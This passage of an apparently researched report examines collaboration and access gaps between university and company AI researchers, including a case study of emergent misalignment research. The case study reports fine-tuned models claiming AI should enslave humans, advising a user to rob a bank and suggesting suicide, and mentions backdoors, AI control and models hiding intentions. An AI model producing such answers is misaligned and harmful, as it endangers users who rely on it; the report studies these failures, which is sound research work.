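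Academics were first authors on about 80 percent of the joint papers that Yamauchi and Katsurai found. Universities may have led these projects, or PhD students may have worked on a company's problem as interns and listed their university. The subject matter does little to show which, since a language model trained on the abstracts could tell joint papers from purely academic ones only 61 percent of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Houssard, however, found that joint teams leaned towards industry's topics.

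The study's main weakness for this report is its sample. Microsoft's Asian laboratory and Alibaba had the most joint papers, and eight of the ten leading academic institutions were Chinese. Google had only 57, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made the top ten. Yamauchi and Katsurai also classed every non-company institution as academic, so a paper by OpenAI and a nonprofit evaluator such as METR would count as university collaboration.

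Preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, provide more recent evidence. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) studied AI preprints from 2021 through 2025 and found that, in every major subfield, joint university and company authorship was well below the level that random mixing would produce.

Random mixing is a demanding standard. If one author in five worked at a company and teams of four formed at random, 59 percent of papers would have authors from both sectors. Researchers mostly write with nearby colleagues, so collaboration between two universities would probably fall below the random level too. The result shows a separation between the sectors, but company restrictions may not be the reason.

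### Papers that companies pay for

A company can also take part in research by funding it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, Ruas et al., 2025) searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences for company funders. The share of papers with company funding rose from less than 2 percent in 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022.

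Gnewuch and Ruas report that company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. They also report that 12, 4 and 2 percent of the papers in these groups were highly cited, but those percentages aren't comparable because each group had a different threshold. The threshold was the group's h-index, the largest number *h* for which *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to qualify, while one with public or nonprofit funding needed 893, because that group was five times larger. The medians are a fairer comparison, though companies may fund researchers who were already successful.

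The evidence for "greater insularity" is weaker than the title suggests. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than papers in general cited them, but the equivalent difference was larger for each of the other two groups. Company-funded papers also cited work that was, on average, about three months newer than the work cited by papers without a funder (4.79 years old compared with 5.03).

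Acknowledgements are an incomplete record of who funded a paper. Authors forget to mention funders, and many don't list free access to models or computing power. Company employees rarely thank their employer for their salary, so a paper written entirely at Google could be counted as having no funder. Company support is probably more extensive than Gnewuch and Ruas could measure.

### Separation within the field

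Researchers who are free to work together may still not do so. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied the divide between people who work on AI safety, including alignment, and those who work on ethics, such as bias and accountability. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew a co-authorship network, in which each author is a point and a line joins any two who have written a paper together.

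In this network, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. In five steps from co-author to co-author, a safety researcher could reach 16.9 percent of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, so the gap is real but not enormous. The most connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the camps. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of the concentration comes from a few very prolific authors and has little to do with the divide.

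The network included only the 22 percent of authors with at least two papers in the sample, and about half of those used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller didn't sort authors by employer, so their results can't show whether company researchers are more isolated than academics. They attribute the divide to different methods, different institutions and disagreement over whether present harms or future catastrophes matter more. An employer's permission to collaborate wouldn't remove any of these causes.

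### Why the industry share fell

The recent publication rules cannot explain all of the decline, because it began before them. Industry papers peaked between 2018 and 2021, and both joint papers and company-funded papers peaked around 2020. Company researchers describe the rules tightening only around 2022. The tighter rules may still have deepened the decline.

Gnewuch and Ruas suggest other causes. Companies found they could get attention by posting technical reports on their own websites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, without waiting for a conference to accept them. The pandemic made researchers more used to preprints, and companies were cutting costs. A company that stopped submitting to conferences for these reasons would disappear from the counts without becoming more secretive.

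Google DeepMind's decline in publications is the one most likely to have been caused by restrictions. In Strauss and colleagues' data, its output of generative AI papers fell more steeply between 2023 and 2024 than any other institution's except Meta's, whose papers they had not fully collected. They thought competition and the move to product work were likely reasons. But Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably fewer papers in 2024. The universities had no product launches to protect, so something else probably also explains part of DeepMind's fall, perhaps a delay before the database recorded new papers.

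A fixed embargo would reduce a company's published output only temporarily. If a company that releases 100 papers a year begins to hold each one for six months, it will release about 50 in the first year and 100 again in the next. A lasting decline would need another explanation, such as the company blocking papers outright or researchers never starting projects. Researchers could look for an embargo's effect by comparing topics, since DeepMind's embargo covers "strategic" papers on generative AI and should not affect its work in other sciences. None of these teams made that comparison.

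### Work outside the records

Conference counts miss much of alignment research because it appears in reports, preprints and posts on forums such as LessWrong. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found only nine conference papers on AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its operators. It found five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. Counting only conference papers leaves out some of the most open work in the field, including drafts that anyone can comment on, and affects nonprofits and independent researchers most.

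Publication records also miss most informal help. A professor who spends an afternoon finding the error in a company team's experiment, or a company engineer who tells a student that an approach has already failed, may get a line in the acknowledgements or nothing. If companies mainly restrict conversations like these, their paper counts could stay high while collaboration became much harder. Co-authorship can also overstate collaboration, since some people on a long author list have never spoken to each other.

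A count of publications doesn't measure how much each one reveals. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, amount of data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. A company report that omits all these details counts as one publication, just as a university paper released with its code, data and weights does.

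## What university researchers cannot reach

Companies often leave out of their reports the details that other researchers need for their experiments. A university group can usually send prompts to a frontier model, and can sometimes pay the company to train a copy on the group's own examples. But it can almost never look inside the model, see its training data or test it before release.

### What each level of access allows

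*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets an outsider only send prompts and read the answers, white-box access gives full use of the model's internal workings, and grey-box access lies between the two. Charnock and colleagues count training a model on custom data as grey-box access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate "outside-the-box" category with training data, source code and internal documents.

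With prompts alone, a researcher can test whether a chatbot abandons a correct answer when the user objects, by asking the same questions with and without an objection and counting the reversals. But prompts can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, because nobody can try every input. Released models also have filters around them, so a researcher may not know whether a refusal came from the model or the filter.

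A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. Some companies show customers a few of these probabilities, which helps in studying rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a researcher who can only send prompts needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A researcher who has the probabilities of the answer's tokens can multiply them to calculate the chance of that exact wording directly.

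*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) applied a measure of this kind to three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material. When the models wrote freely, between 27 and 35 percent of their answers were misaligned. The paper also took fixed pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each model towards the misaligned one. Each model shifted that way on nine of ten test pairs. Such a measure can detect a change that a few sampled answers might miss, but it can't show what changed inside the model.

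Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Some companies sell this as a service, in which they train a copy of their model on examples the customer uploads. The customer can send prompts to the new model, but the company keeps the weights. A researcher can use the service to test whether a bad habit learned in one task spreads to others. The researcher can't find out whether the company's safety training made the model more or less prone to this, because customers never get a version without that training. The company also chooses the training method and can reject the examples.

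While a model processes text, its layers produce numbers called activations. A researcher who can read them can investigate whether the model internally represents a statement as false while asserting it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that activations recorded before fine-tuning helped predict how badly a model would answer particular questions afterwards. But a researcher who can only read activations can't find out how a different training method would have changed them.

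A researcher with a model's full weights can change the training method and test whether a safeguard survives a determined attempt to train it away. Nobody can withdraw the researcher's copy. When a company retires a model that it alone holds, outsiders can no longer repeat their experiments on it. But researchers can't tell from the weights which training documents led to a behaviour, and few developers of open-weight models publish their training data.

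With the training data and enough computing power, researchers could remove one kind of text, retrain the model and see whether a behaviour disappears. With access to unreleased models, they could look for dangerous abilities before the public can use them. To learn how a model affects its users over several months, they would need usage records from after its release.

### Why companies limit access

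The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term exactly. Elsewhere, developers mostly decide how much access to give. They have some good reasons to be careful. Charnock and colleagues explain that outsiders can use output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, which companies treat as trade secrets. Deeper access might let someone reconstruct part of the weights. A researcher who learns how to defeat a model's safeguards could also leak the method, and an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another.

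Companies can reduce these risks without refusing access. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting outsiders study a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can also log everything they do, give them accounts that expire, or have them work on its premises. These arrangements take staff time, which is scarce before a launch, and some of the tools for protecting secrets are still too slow for very large models.

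University groups are harder for a company's security staff to deal with than the professional evaluators Charnock and colleagues wrote about. Students come and go, few departments can protect a secret from a determined thief, and academics want to publish what they find. A company may have to trust ten people at a university to get the work that two specialists at a nonprofit evaluator would do.

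Even outsiders given access to a model before release get little time with it. The European code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with so little time mostly run tests they already have. A doctoral student who needs two months to design an experiment would lose access before finishing the code.

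### Money and computing power

Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, according to Transformer. Few alignment projects involve training a frontier model from scratch, so a company's everyday research spending is a fairer comparison.

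*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $528,000 over 220 working days. The heaviest users used as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

The table compares these sums with pay and with the philanthropic grant that launched Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. CACM's *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?* gives the academic pay, and Entrepreneur's *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* gives the OpenAI salaries, based on federal visa filings.

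| Item | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Doctoral student's pay at a top US university | 25,000 to 35,000 |
| Postdoctoral researcher's pay | 60,000 to 90,000 |
| OpenAI research scientist's salary | 245,000 to 685,000 |
| Median OpenAI researcher's use of AI | 528,000 |
| Launch grant for the Berkeley centre, averaged over five years | 1,111,000 |
| Use of AI at $23,000 a day | 5,060,000 |

The AI that the median OpenAI researcher uses in about twelve working days costs as much as a doctoral student is paid in a year. Each year of the Berkeley grant, which had to fund a whole centre, would cover a year of AI use for two such researchers. One person spending $23,000 a day on AI would use up nearly all of the five-year grant in a year.

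These comparisons make the gap in alignment research look larger than it is. OpenAI runs its own models for less than it charges customers, and the figure covers all its researchers, most of whom don't work on alignment. Coding agents account for much of the AI use, and they are still unreliable at some jobs. Udinmwen reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved complex code for running models. But the figure may soon be too low. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that researchers' use had recently been growing at that pace.

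Academics can buy the same kind of help in smaller amounts. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that cheap AI tools can give researchers at poorer institutions help with programming and statistics that only well-funded laboratories used to have. Saurabh Bagchi, the Purdue professor who wrote the CACM article, argues that money doesn't produce the most original ideas, and credits academics with backpropagation, the method used to train almost all neural networks. A theorist with a good idea about why models deceive people may need very little computing, but a group testing whether a frontier model deceives people has to pay for enough use of that model.

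### Programmes that narrow the gap

AI companies give some researchers free use of their models. Through its Researcher Access Program, OpenAI has offered credits worth up to $1,000, valid for a year, and reviewed applications every quarter. Anthropic gives outside researchers credits specifically for safety and alignment work and considers applications monthly. A thousand dollars is enough for a careful study with short prompts, but the median OpenAI researcher uses that much in about three hours. Ordinary credits also don't give access to activations or unreleased models, so groups that need those have to negotiate a contract.

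Governments have tried to supply computing power directly. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, with computers and cloud credits from federal agencies and companies. Researchers based in the United States submit proposals and receive computing time instead of cash. The first call for projects gave priority to safe and trustworthy AI. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $433 million a year, which would pay for the AI use of about 820 researchers at the OpenAI median. The pilot has received only a small part of that money.

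Even with free computing, a student may struggle to study the internals of a large model. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, more than ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by David Bau at Northeastern University with $9 million from the National Science Foundation, keeps such models loaded on shared computers. A researcher writes a short program specifying which activations to read or change, sends it to the service and gets the results back. Many people can share one copy of the model, so none of them needs to own the hardware.

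The service works with open-weight models, so researchers can't use it to study what happens inside Claude or GPT-6. Its design resembles the interface that Charnock and colleagues recommend, in which outsiders run experiments on a model they can't download. A frontier company could offer something similar for its own models if it were willing to accept the remaining security risk and pay for support staff.

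Some safety tests involve attacking a model's safeguards, which companies' terms of service often forbid. A researcher who breaks the terms may lose their account and could, in principle, face a lawsuit. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, under which companies would promise not to sue people who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting flaws responsibly. Companies would also agree not to suspend these researchers' accounts. Suspension is the likelier threat, because suing an academic would make a company look bad, while an automated system can close an account in the middle of an experiment without anyone at the company noticing.

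Several companies already make such promises for conventional security research, such as looking for ways into their servers. Rules for research on a model's behaviour are harder to write, because a good-faith test can look just like an attempt at misuse. If the company decides who is acting in good faith, it could exclude its critics. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that independent bodies, including universities, could vet researchers in advance. A safe harbour would make existing access safer to use but would not extend it. It would also bind only the company that offers it, so a prosecutor or another company could still take action.

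In 2024, the US Copyright Office considered a request from researchers for an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks, so that they could test AI systems for bias and other harms. The office declined to recommend the exemption, partly because most of the obstacles the researchers described came from the companies' control over their own services. Congress could pass a broader protection, but until it does, researchers depend on each company's willingness to allow testing.

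### How outsiders found emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a surprising result in alignment research. They worked at the nonprofit Truthful AI, several universities and the UK AI Security Institute. They paired each of 6,000 requests for programming help with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o, one of the company's leading models at the time, on these examples.

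The new model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and harmful advice in response to innocent requests. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because nothing in the training examples mentioned harming people.

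Betley and colleagues then tested simpler explanations. A model trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did one trained on the same flawed code when the user in the training examples requested it for a security class. This suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code. The effect also appeared, more weakly, in open-weight models, so other groups could study it without OpenAI's permission. Betley and colleagues could describe when the effect occurred but could not fully explain why.

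Four months later, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) offered one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and credited Betley's team with the discovery. They first showed that fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance had the same effect as fine-tuning it on insecure code. After training on wrong answers about cars, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

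They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. The autoencoder is a second, simpler network that breaks activations down into features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable idea. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, the text the model first learned from. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that fine-tuning had strengthened most and turned each one up to see how the model's answers changed.

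One feature with a particularly strong effect responded most, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues concluded that a model probably learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the imitation of villains because it makes those answers more likely, and the model then behaves like a villain in general.

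The feature also became noticeably more active before tests of the model's answers detected any misalignment. This happened when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, while the tests detected misalignment only at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. Training on only about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misalignment.

OpenAI's researchers also had versions of their models that the company had never trained to refuse harmful requests. When they fine-tuned such a version of GPT-4o on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did, so safety training neither caused the effect nor prevented it. They were surprised to find that, even before this fine-tuning, the internal version sometimes suggested suicide to users who hadn't mentioned it. Outside researchers could not have discovered this, because OpenAI never released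 the model.

OpenAI shared the work publicly. Wang and colleagues presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026, and the company published a follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. The follow-up found that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that strengthening certain ones again can restore good behaviour.

The case shows that people outside a company can make an important discovery about its model. Betley's team needed only the fine-tuning service, some open-weight models and the idea of asking a coding model about things other than code. OpenAI's researchers had far better tools but learned of the problem from outsiders. They also used the outsiders' test questions and acknowledged that their search was easier because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for.

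It is less clear that explaining the effect required inside access. Wang and colleagues mention two other teams studying it at the same time that reached compatible results. One of those teams produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights, small enough for a laptop. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) repeated much of OpenAI's analysis at the University of Bonn, using four open-weight models. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time.

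The Bonn group then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text that activated these features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This fits the idea that models learn the personas from human writing, though proving it would require removing such stories and training again. But the group was working 14 months after OpenAI had published its method, and nobody knows how soon academics would have found the toxic persona without that paper.

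Researchers could study GPT-4o itself, including the effect of its safety training, only because OpenAI gave them access. Experiments on open-weight models can show that a mechanism exists, but not that it operates in a particular closed model. Even the original discovery depended on OpenAI, which could have rejected the flawed code or closed the service. A single success is also weak evidence of how many problems outsiders miss. If the next problem appears only in an unreleased model, or after a kind of training that no company sells as a service, no university group will be able to find it.

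### Whether to work inside or outside

Researchers who worry about AI disagree over how much this access is worth. The dispute sharpened in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. A few days later Joe Benton, who had left the company's safety team two weeks before, explained his decision in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He also fears that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He was about to join METR to show that independent checks are possible.

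Benton's argument supports outside evaluation more than it supports university research. METR can do its job only if companies give it access, and it may have to keep some of what it learns confidential. Benton accepts that evaluators alone can't solve the problem. He also wants companies to disclose more about their progress, report accidents and near misses, and be assessed against minimum standards.

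In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warn that expertise is collecting in a "Silicon Tower" as professors and students leave universities for AI companies. They note that OpenAI estimates AI agents do 3.1 days of work for every day its median researcher works, and that its staff use models months ahead of the public ones. Society needs people who understand such systems to help govern them. If nearly all of those people work for the companies, governments and courts will have few independent experts to consult.

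The most direct appeal came on October 8 from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI whose students work throughout the industry. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he asked employees of these companies to consider whether they wanted to be part of the race. He conceded that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public, but argued that companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model.

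Bengio could also point researchers who leave companies to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it that month. At OpenAI's November rate, that would cover the median researcher's AI use for about 380 years, so researchers who leave a company don't have to settle for a few thousand dollars of credits. But few university groups have that much money, and Bengio was recruiting for his own organisation.

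*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an online essay about careers at frontier companies, argues that many kinds of safety research benefit enormously from direct access to the newest models and the systems around them. Its examples are testing models for dangerous capabilities, deliberately building models that misbehave in order to study them, and finding ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. It adds that research on models' internals increasingly needs a lot of computing power.

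A stronger argument for working at a company is that researchers there can more easily get their results used. Frontier companies will train their next models whether or not safety-minded people work there, and somebody has to put alignment methods into practice. An insider who finds a flaw can tell the people training the model within a day, while a professor who finds it after release can publish a paper and hope that someone at the company reads it. If every researcher who agreed with Bengio resigned, the companies would have fewer people able to recognise a dangerous result and fewer who would object to ignoring it. Benton says that many of his former colleagues feel trapped by a version of this reasoning because they expect less conscientious people to replace them.

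This argument assumes that managers listen. If a company releases its models on schedule regardless of what its safety team finds, the team may mainly help the company sell them and reassure the public. Insiders can judge this better than outsiders, but their salaries and shares make it comfortable to believe their work matters. Bengio admits he made a similar mistake, playing down the risks of AI for years because he loved his work. Researchers who leave companies can also deceive themselves by assuming that independence gives them influence.

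Whether a university or a company is the better choice depends partly on the research question. University researchers can make good progress with open-weight models on why fine-tuning spreads bad behaviour, and they can share every failed experiment. But finding out whether the next Claude or GPT model will hide its intentions requires seeing that model before release, which means working for the company or for one of the few evaluators given access.

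A job at a company may not provide that access either, because access varies within companies. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. Before giving up the freedom to publish, a researcher would do well to ask which models the team can use before release, whether it can read their activations and train its own versions, and how much computing time each person gets.

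## Agreements between universities and companies

A university group can sometimes work with a company's model or data without anyone changing jobs. The university and the company first have to agree on who will own the results and whether the company can delay a paper. The terms depend largely on whether the company is paying for a project, hiring a person or donating money.

### Five ways to work together

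The table gives common terms at American universities. Individual contracts differ, sometimes a great deal.

| Form | Who usually owns the results | Who can delay publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored research | The university, with an option for the sponsor to license inventions | The sponsor, often for 30 to 90 days |
| Joint appointment | Whichever employer the researcher did the work for | The company, for work done under its contract |
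| Internship | The company | The company, often with no fixed limit |
| Company fellowship | The university or the student | Usually nobody outside the university |
| Unrestricted gift | The university or the researcher | Nobody outside the university |

In sponsored research, a company pays a university group to carry out an agreed project. The company reads the group's papers before submission so that it can remove its own confidential information or apply for a patent. Many universities refuse to let a sponsor veto publication, partly because US export controls exempt fundamental research only if the researchers are free to publish it. A university that accepted a veto could need a government licence before some foreign students could join the project.

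A researcher with a joint appointment works part of the week for each employer, and it can be hard to say which job an idea came from. Even a short visit to a company can lead to a dispute over ownership. Mark Holodniy, a researcher at Stanford, had agreed to assign his future inventions to the university. He then went to the biotechnology company Cetus to learn a technique and signed a visitor's form with the words "do hereby assign". Roche later bought the relevant business from Cetus. A court found that the wording in Cetus's form took effect first, and in *Stanford v. Roche* (2011) the Supreme Court rejected Stanford's argument that federal funding had automatically made the university the owner. Stanford therefore could not stop Roche from using a method of measuring HIV.

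Interns are temporary employees and sign much the same confidentiality and invention terms as permanent staff. The university usually signs nothing, which makes internships quick to arrange. A student who wants to use the work in a thesis needs the company's written permission before starting. The company's publication review applies to any paper from the internship, even if the student's supervisor wrote half of it.

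"Fellowship" can mean two things. In the older kind, a company pays a doctoral student's fees and living costs, and the student stays at the university under the university's rules. In the newer kind, the fellow joins a programme that the company runs, and the terms in the table may not apply. Anthropic's programme, as the company described it in 2025, pays fellows to work with its researchers on a project for several months, mostly using open-weight models and public interfaces. Anthropic expects the project to produce a public paper. If fellows don't handle secrets, a reviewer has less to remove from their papers, but they also see less of the company's work than an employee would.

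An unrestricted gift from a company supports a professor's research without requiring any particular result. The professor could use it to study the company's own model. The company could then stop giving without having to explain why.

### A contract template and the negotiation behind it

In the spring of 2024, a university team wanted to build an AI that could bargain on a large online marketplace. The company that ran it had millions of records of real negotiations. Before work could start, lawyers spent months exchanging dozens of versions of the contract. The first draft would have given the company "all results, reports, analytical models, inventions, software or methodologies" from the research, which, read literally, included the team's paper.

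The researchers ended the deadlock by joining the negotiation and explaining which products of the work would contain company data. In *Position* (2026), Bergemann and Ghili of Yale and Mekel-Bobrov of eBay turned the resulting contract into a template for others. Under the template, the company keeps models trained on its private data, but nearly everything else is treated differently.

Its most important clause defines "The Science". In the original contract, this meant equations, model architectures (the design of a network before training), descriptions of algorithms and charts that contain no company data. It also covered untrained models and models trained only on public data or on simulations made with public tools. The university owns all of this and promises to release it, together with the training code, any benchmarks and the paper. Bergemann and colleagues want a specific list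 because a vague phrase such as "academic purposes" would postpone the argument until someone tried to publish.

The second clause gives the company ownership of any model trained on its data, whoever designed the model. An attacker can sometimes use trained weights to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, or even to reconstruct the record. The clause also covers fine-tuning. If the team fine-tunes an open-weight model on private negotiations, the company owns the new weights, though the original weights stay open.

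The university needs the trained model to test whether its method works, so a research licence lets the team evaluate the weights and publish the findings, but not distribute, deploy or sell the model. Training takes place on the company's computers, and transfer logs record anything copied off them. In exchange, the company can use the university's part of the work for any purpose without paying.

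Bergemann and colleagues also argue that professors who have released their code no longer have a reason to build a business on it, so the company isn't training a future competitor. This is too optimistic, because many start-ups sell products built on open code, and the people who wrote the code have a head start.

When the paper is ready, the company has 30 days to check that no figure or table contains private information. It can ask for a delay of up to 90 days if the work contains something patentable. If this delay starts after the 30 days, the longest wait is about four months, two months shorter than DeepMind's embargo. The company can't hold the paper back by calling The Science confidential, because it has already agreed that it isn't.

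The evidence for the template comes from one negotiation, described by people who took part in it. Bergemann and colleagues say that projects like theirs routinely fail to start, but they don't say how many. Companies and academics often write papers together, but many of these papers may come from internships, which rarely require the university's and the company's lawyers to reach an agreement. The template could still help with projects that need a company's private data, for which a student internship isn't enough.

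Bergemann and colleagues claim that AI companies already follow the same rule with their own staff. Their examples are DeepMind's AlphaGo, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3, whose developers published the methods but kept the weights private. They conclude that the science alone gives a company no competitive advantage. OpenAI's later decision to withhold GPT-4's training method is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

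A marketplace's main secret is its customers' data, while a frontier AI company also wants to hide how it designs and trains its models. Such a company would probably reject a definition of science that covered every architecture the university team saw, but it might accept one limited to methods the team developed.

### A university team studying deception

Bergemann and colleagues wrote with commercial data in mind and don't discuss alignment research. Applying their template to a study of deception is an extrapolation, and a lawyer might read some of the clauses differently.

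Suppose a university group wants to know whether a company's unreleased chatbot deceives its users. The company lets the group send prompts, read activations and fine-tune copies on its servers. The group writes 500 scenarios in which the chatbot could gain by lying, along with code to grade the answers. It also builds a lie detector, a small model trained to tell honest answers from dishonest ones using the chatbot's activations. The chatbot lies in 60 of the scenarios, or 12 percent.

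| Product of the study | Open or closed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios and grading code | Open | The group wrote them without company data |
| Method for building the lie detector | Open | It is a description of an algorithm |
| Fine-tuned copies of the chatbot | Closed | They contain the company's weights |
| The trained lie detector | Probably closed | It learned from a private model's activations |
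| Transcripts of the lies | Unclear | They may show features the company hasn't announced |
| The finding that it lies 12 percent of the time | Unclear | The licence allows findings, but the definition of science leaves them out |

Another group could use the open items to repeat the study on a different model. But the template gives the least protection to the 12 percent figure, which the public would most want to know. The research licence allows the group to publish findings, so the company would struggle to argue that the whole paper was forbidden. The promise not to claim confidentiality, however, applies only to The Science, and a measured rate of lying isn't an equation, an architecture or an algorithm. A reviewer who disliked the figure could therefore call it confidential information about an unreleased product.

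This gap probably mattered little to the marketplace, because a paper showing that an experimental bargaining program performed badly would not have hurt it much, but the gap matters a lot to a company that is about to sell the chatbot.

An extra clause in the agreement could give the university ownership of findings about the model's behaviour and bar the company from delaying, altering or refusing a paper because the findings are unfavourable. The company could still remove details on a list agreed in advance, such as the model's size, users' personal information and instructions that would help someone misuse the model. To protect the launch date, it could also hold the paper until the model's release or for 90 days, whichever came first.

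The clause should also let the group name the model, because the company would feel little pressure to fix a chatbot that the paper doesn't name. If the company ends the project early, the group should be able to publish the results it already has. The contract needs to name a neutral person to decide whether a disputed detail is on the list. Otherwise the company's reviewers would decide, and the clause would give the group little protection.

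A company might refuse to sign an agreement that lets researchers publish without its approval, but favorable results about its model are much more convincing when the researchers were free to publish unfavorable ones. If five groups test the model and only one finds no deception, a company with a veto can block the other four papers, so the public sees only the favorable result. Readers who know about the veto have good reason to discount that result. Outsiders shouldn't read too much into a refusal, though, since company lawyers turn down unfamiliar clauses for many reasons.

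### Money and independence

A contract that protects one paper can't oblige the company to fund the next project. A professor whose students depend on that funding, or on continued access to the company's models, has a reason to avoid annoying the company. A safe harbour would not remove that reason, because it doesn't guarantee grants.

The best measurements of sponsors' influence on research come from medicine. A 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who had funded them. Studies funded by the manufacturer were about a third more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the product. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsors may have influenced choices those measures miss, such as which treatment to compare the product with.

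There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of alignment research. Company-funded AI papers have high citation counts, but these don't show whether the conclusions suited the funder. If the pattern in medical research carries over, it should be strongest when a group tests its funder's own model. Researchers who prove results about reward functions have much less room to favor a funder.

The evidence specific to AI safety is mostly opinion. In the interviews for *Studying People to Study AI*, a policy manager at a nonprofit said that companies have business reasons to make their models look robust, and worried that people believe them anyway because they employ the best scientists. That nonprofit pays for student fellowships at universities, which it regards as more neutral and better at ethical oversight. But 14 of the 17 people interviewed worked in academia and only one worked at a company,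 so the doubts came largely from people outside companies. One doctoral student noted an opposite prejudice among people in AI safety, who assume that much of the good research hasn't come from traditional academia.

Joint appointments can create divided loyalties even when the employer behaves well. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, worked for both the University of Toronto and Google for years. When he left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He added that Google had acted very responsibly. Hinton was famous and near the end of his career. A younger professor who owns company shares and whose students hope for internships may find it harder to speak out, and the students may notice which topics their supervisor avoids.

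Companies can fairly reply that independent researchers often lack the facts, because a group that takes no company money and signs no agreement can test only what the public can use. Such a group could not have tested the unreleased version of GPT-4o in which OpenAI's staff found unexpected misbehaviour. Academics also have their own interests, since an alarming result about a famous chatbot gets more attention than a reassuring one. An outside study of an unreleased model is often realistic only if it depends on the company in some way.

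Readers can judge a company-supported study better if the paper lists any shares the researchers hold in the company and everything it provided, including free use of its models. Disclosure doesn't make a professor less dependent on the company, but a second funder does, because the group can then continue without the first. Funds such as the UK's Alignment Project also help by having a government institute choose the projects that company money supports.

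### The Copenhagen dispute

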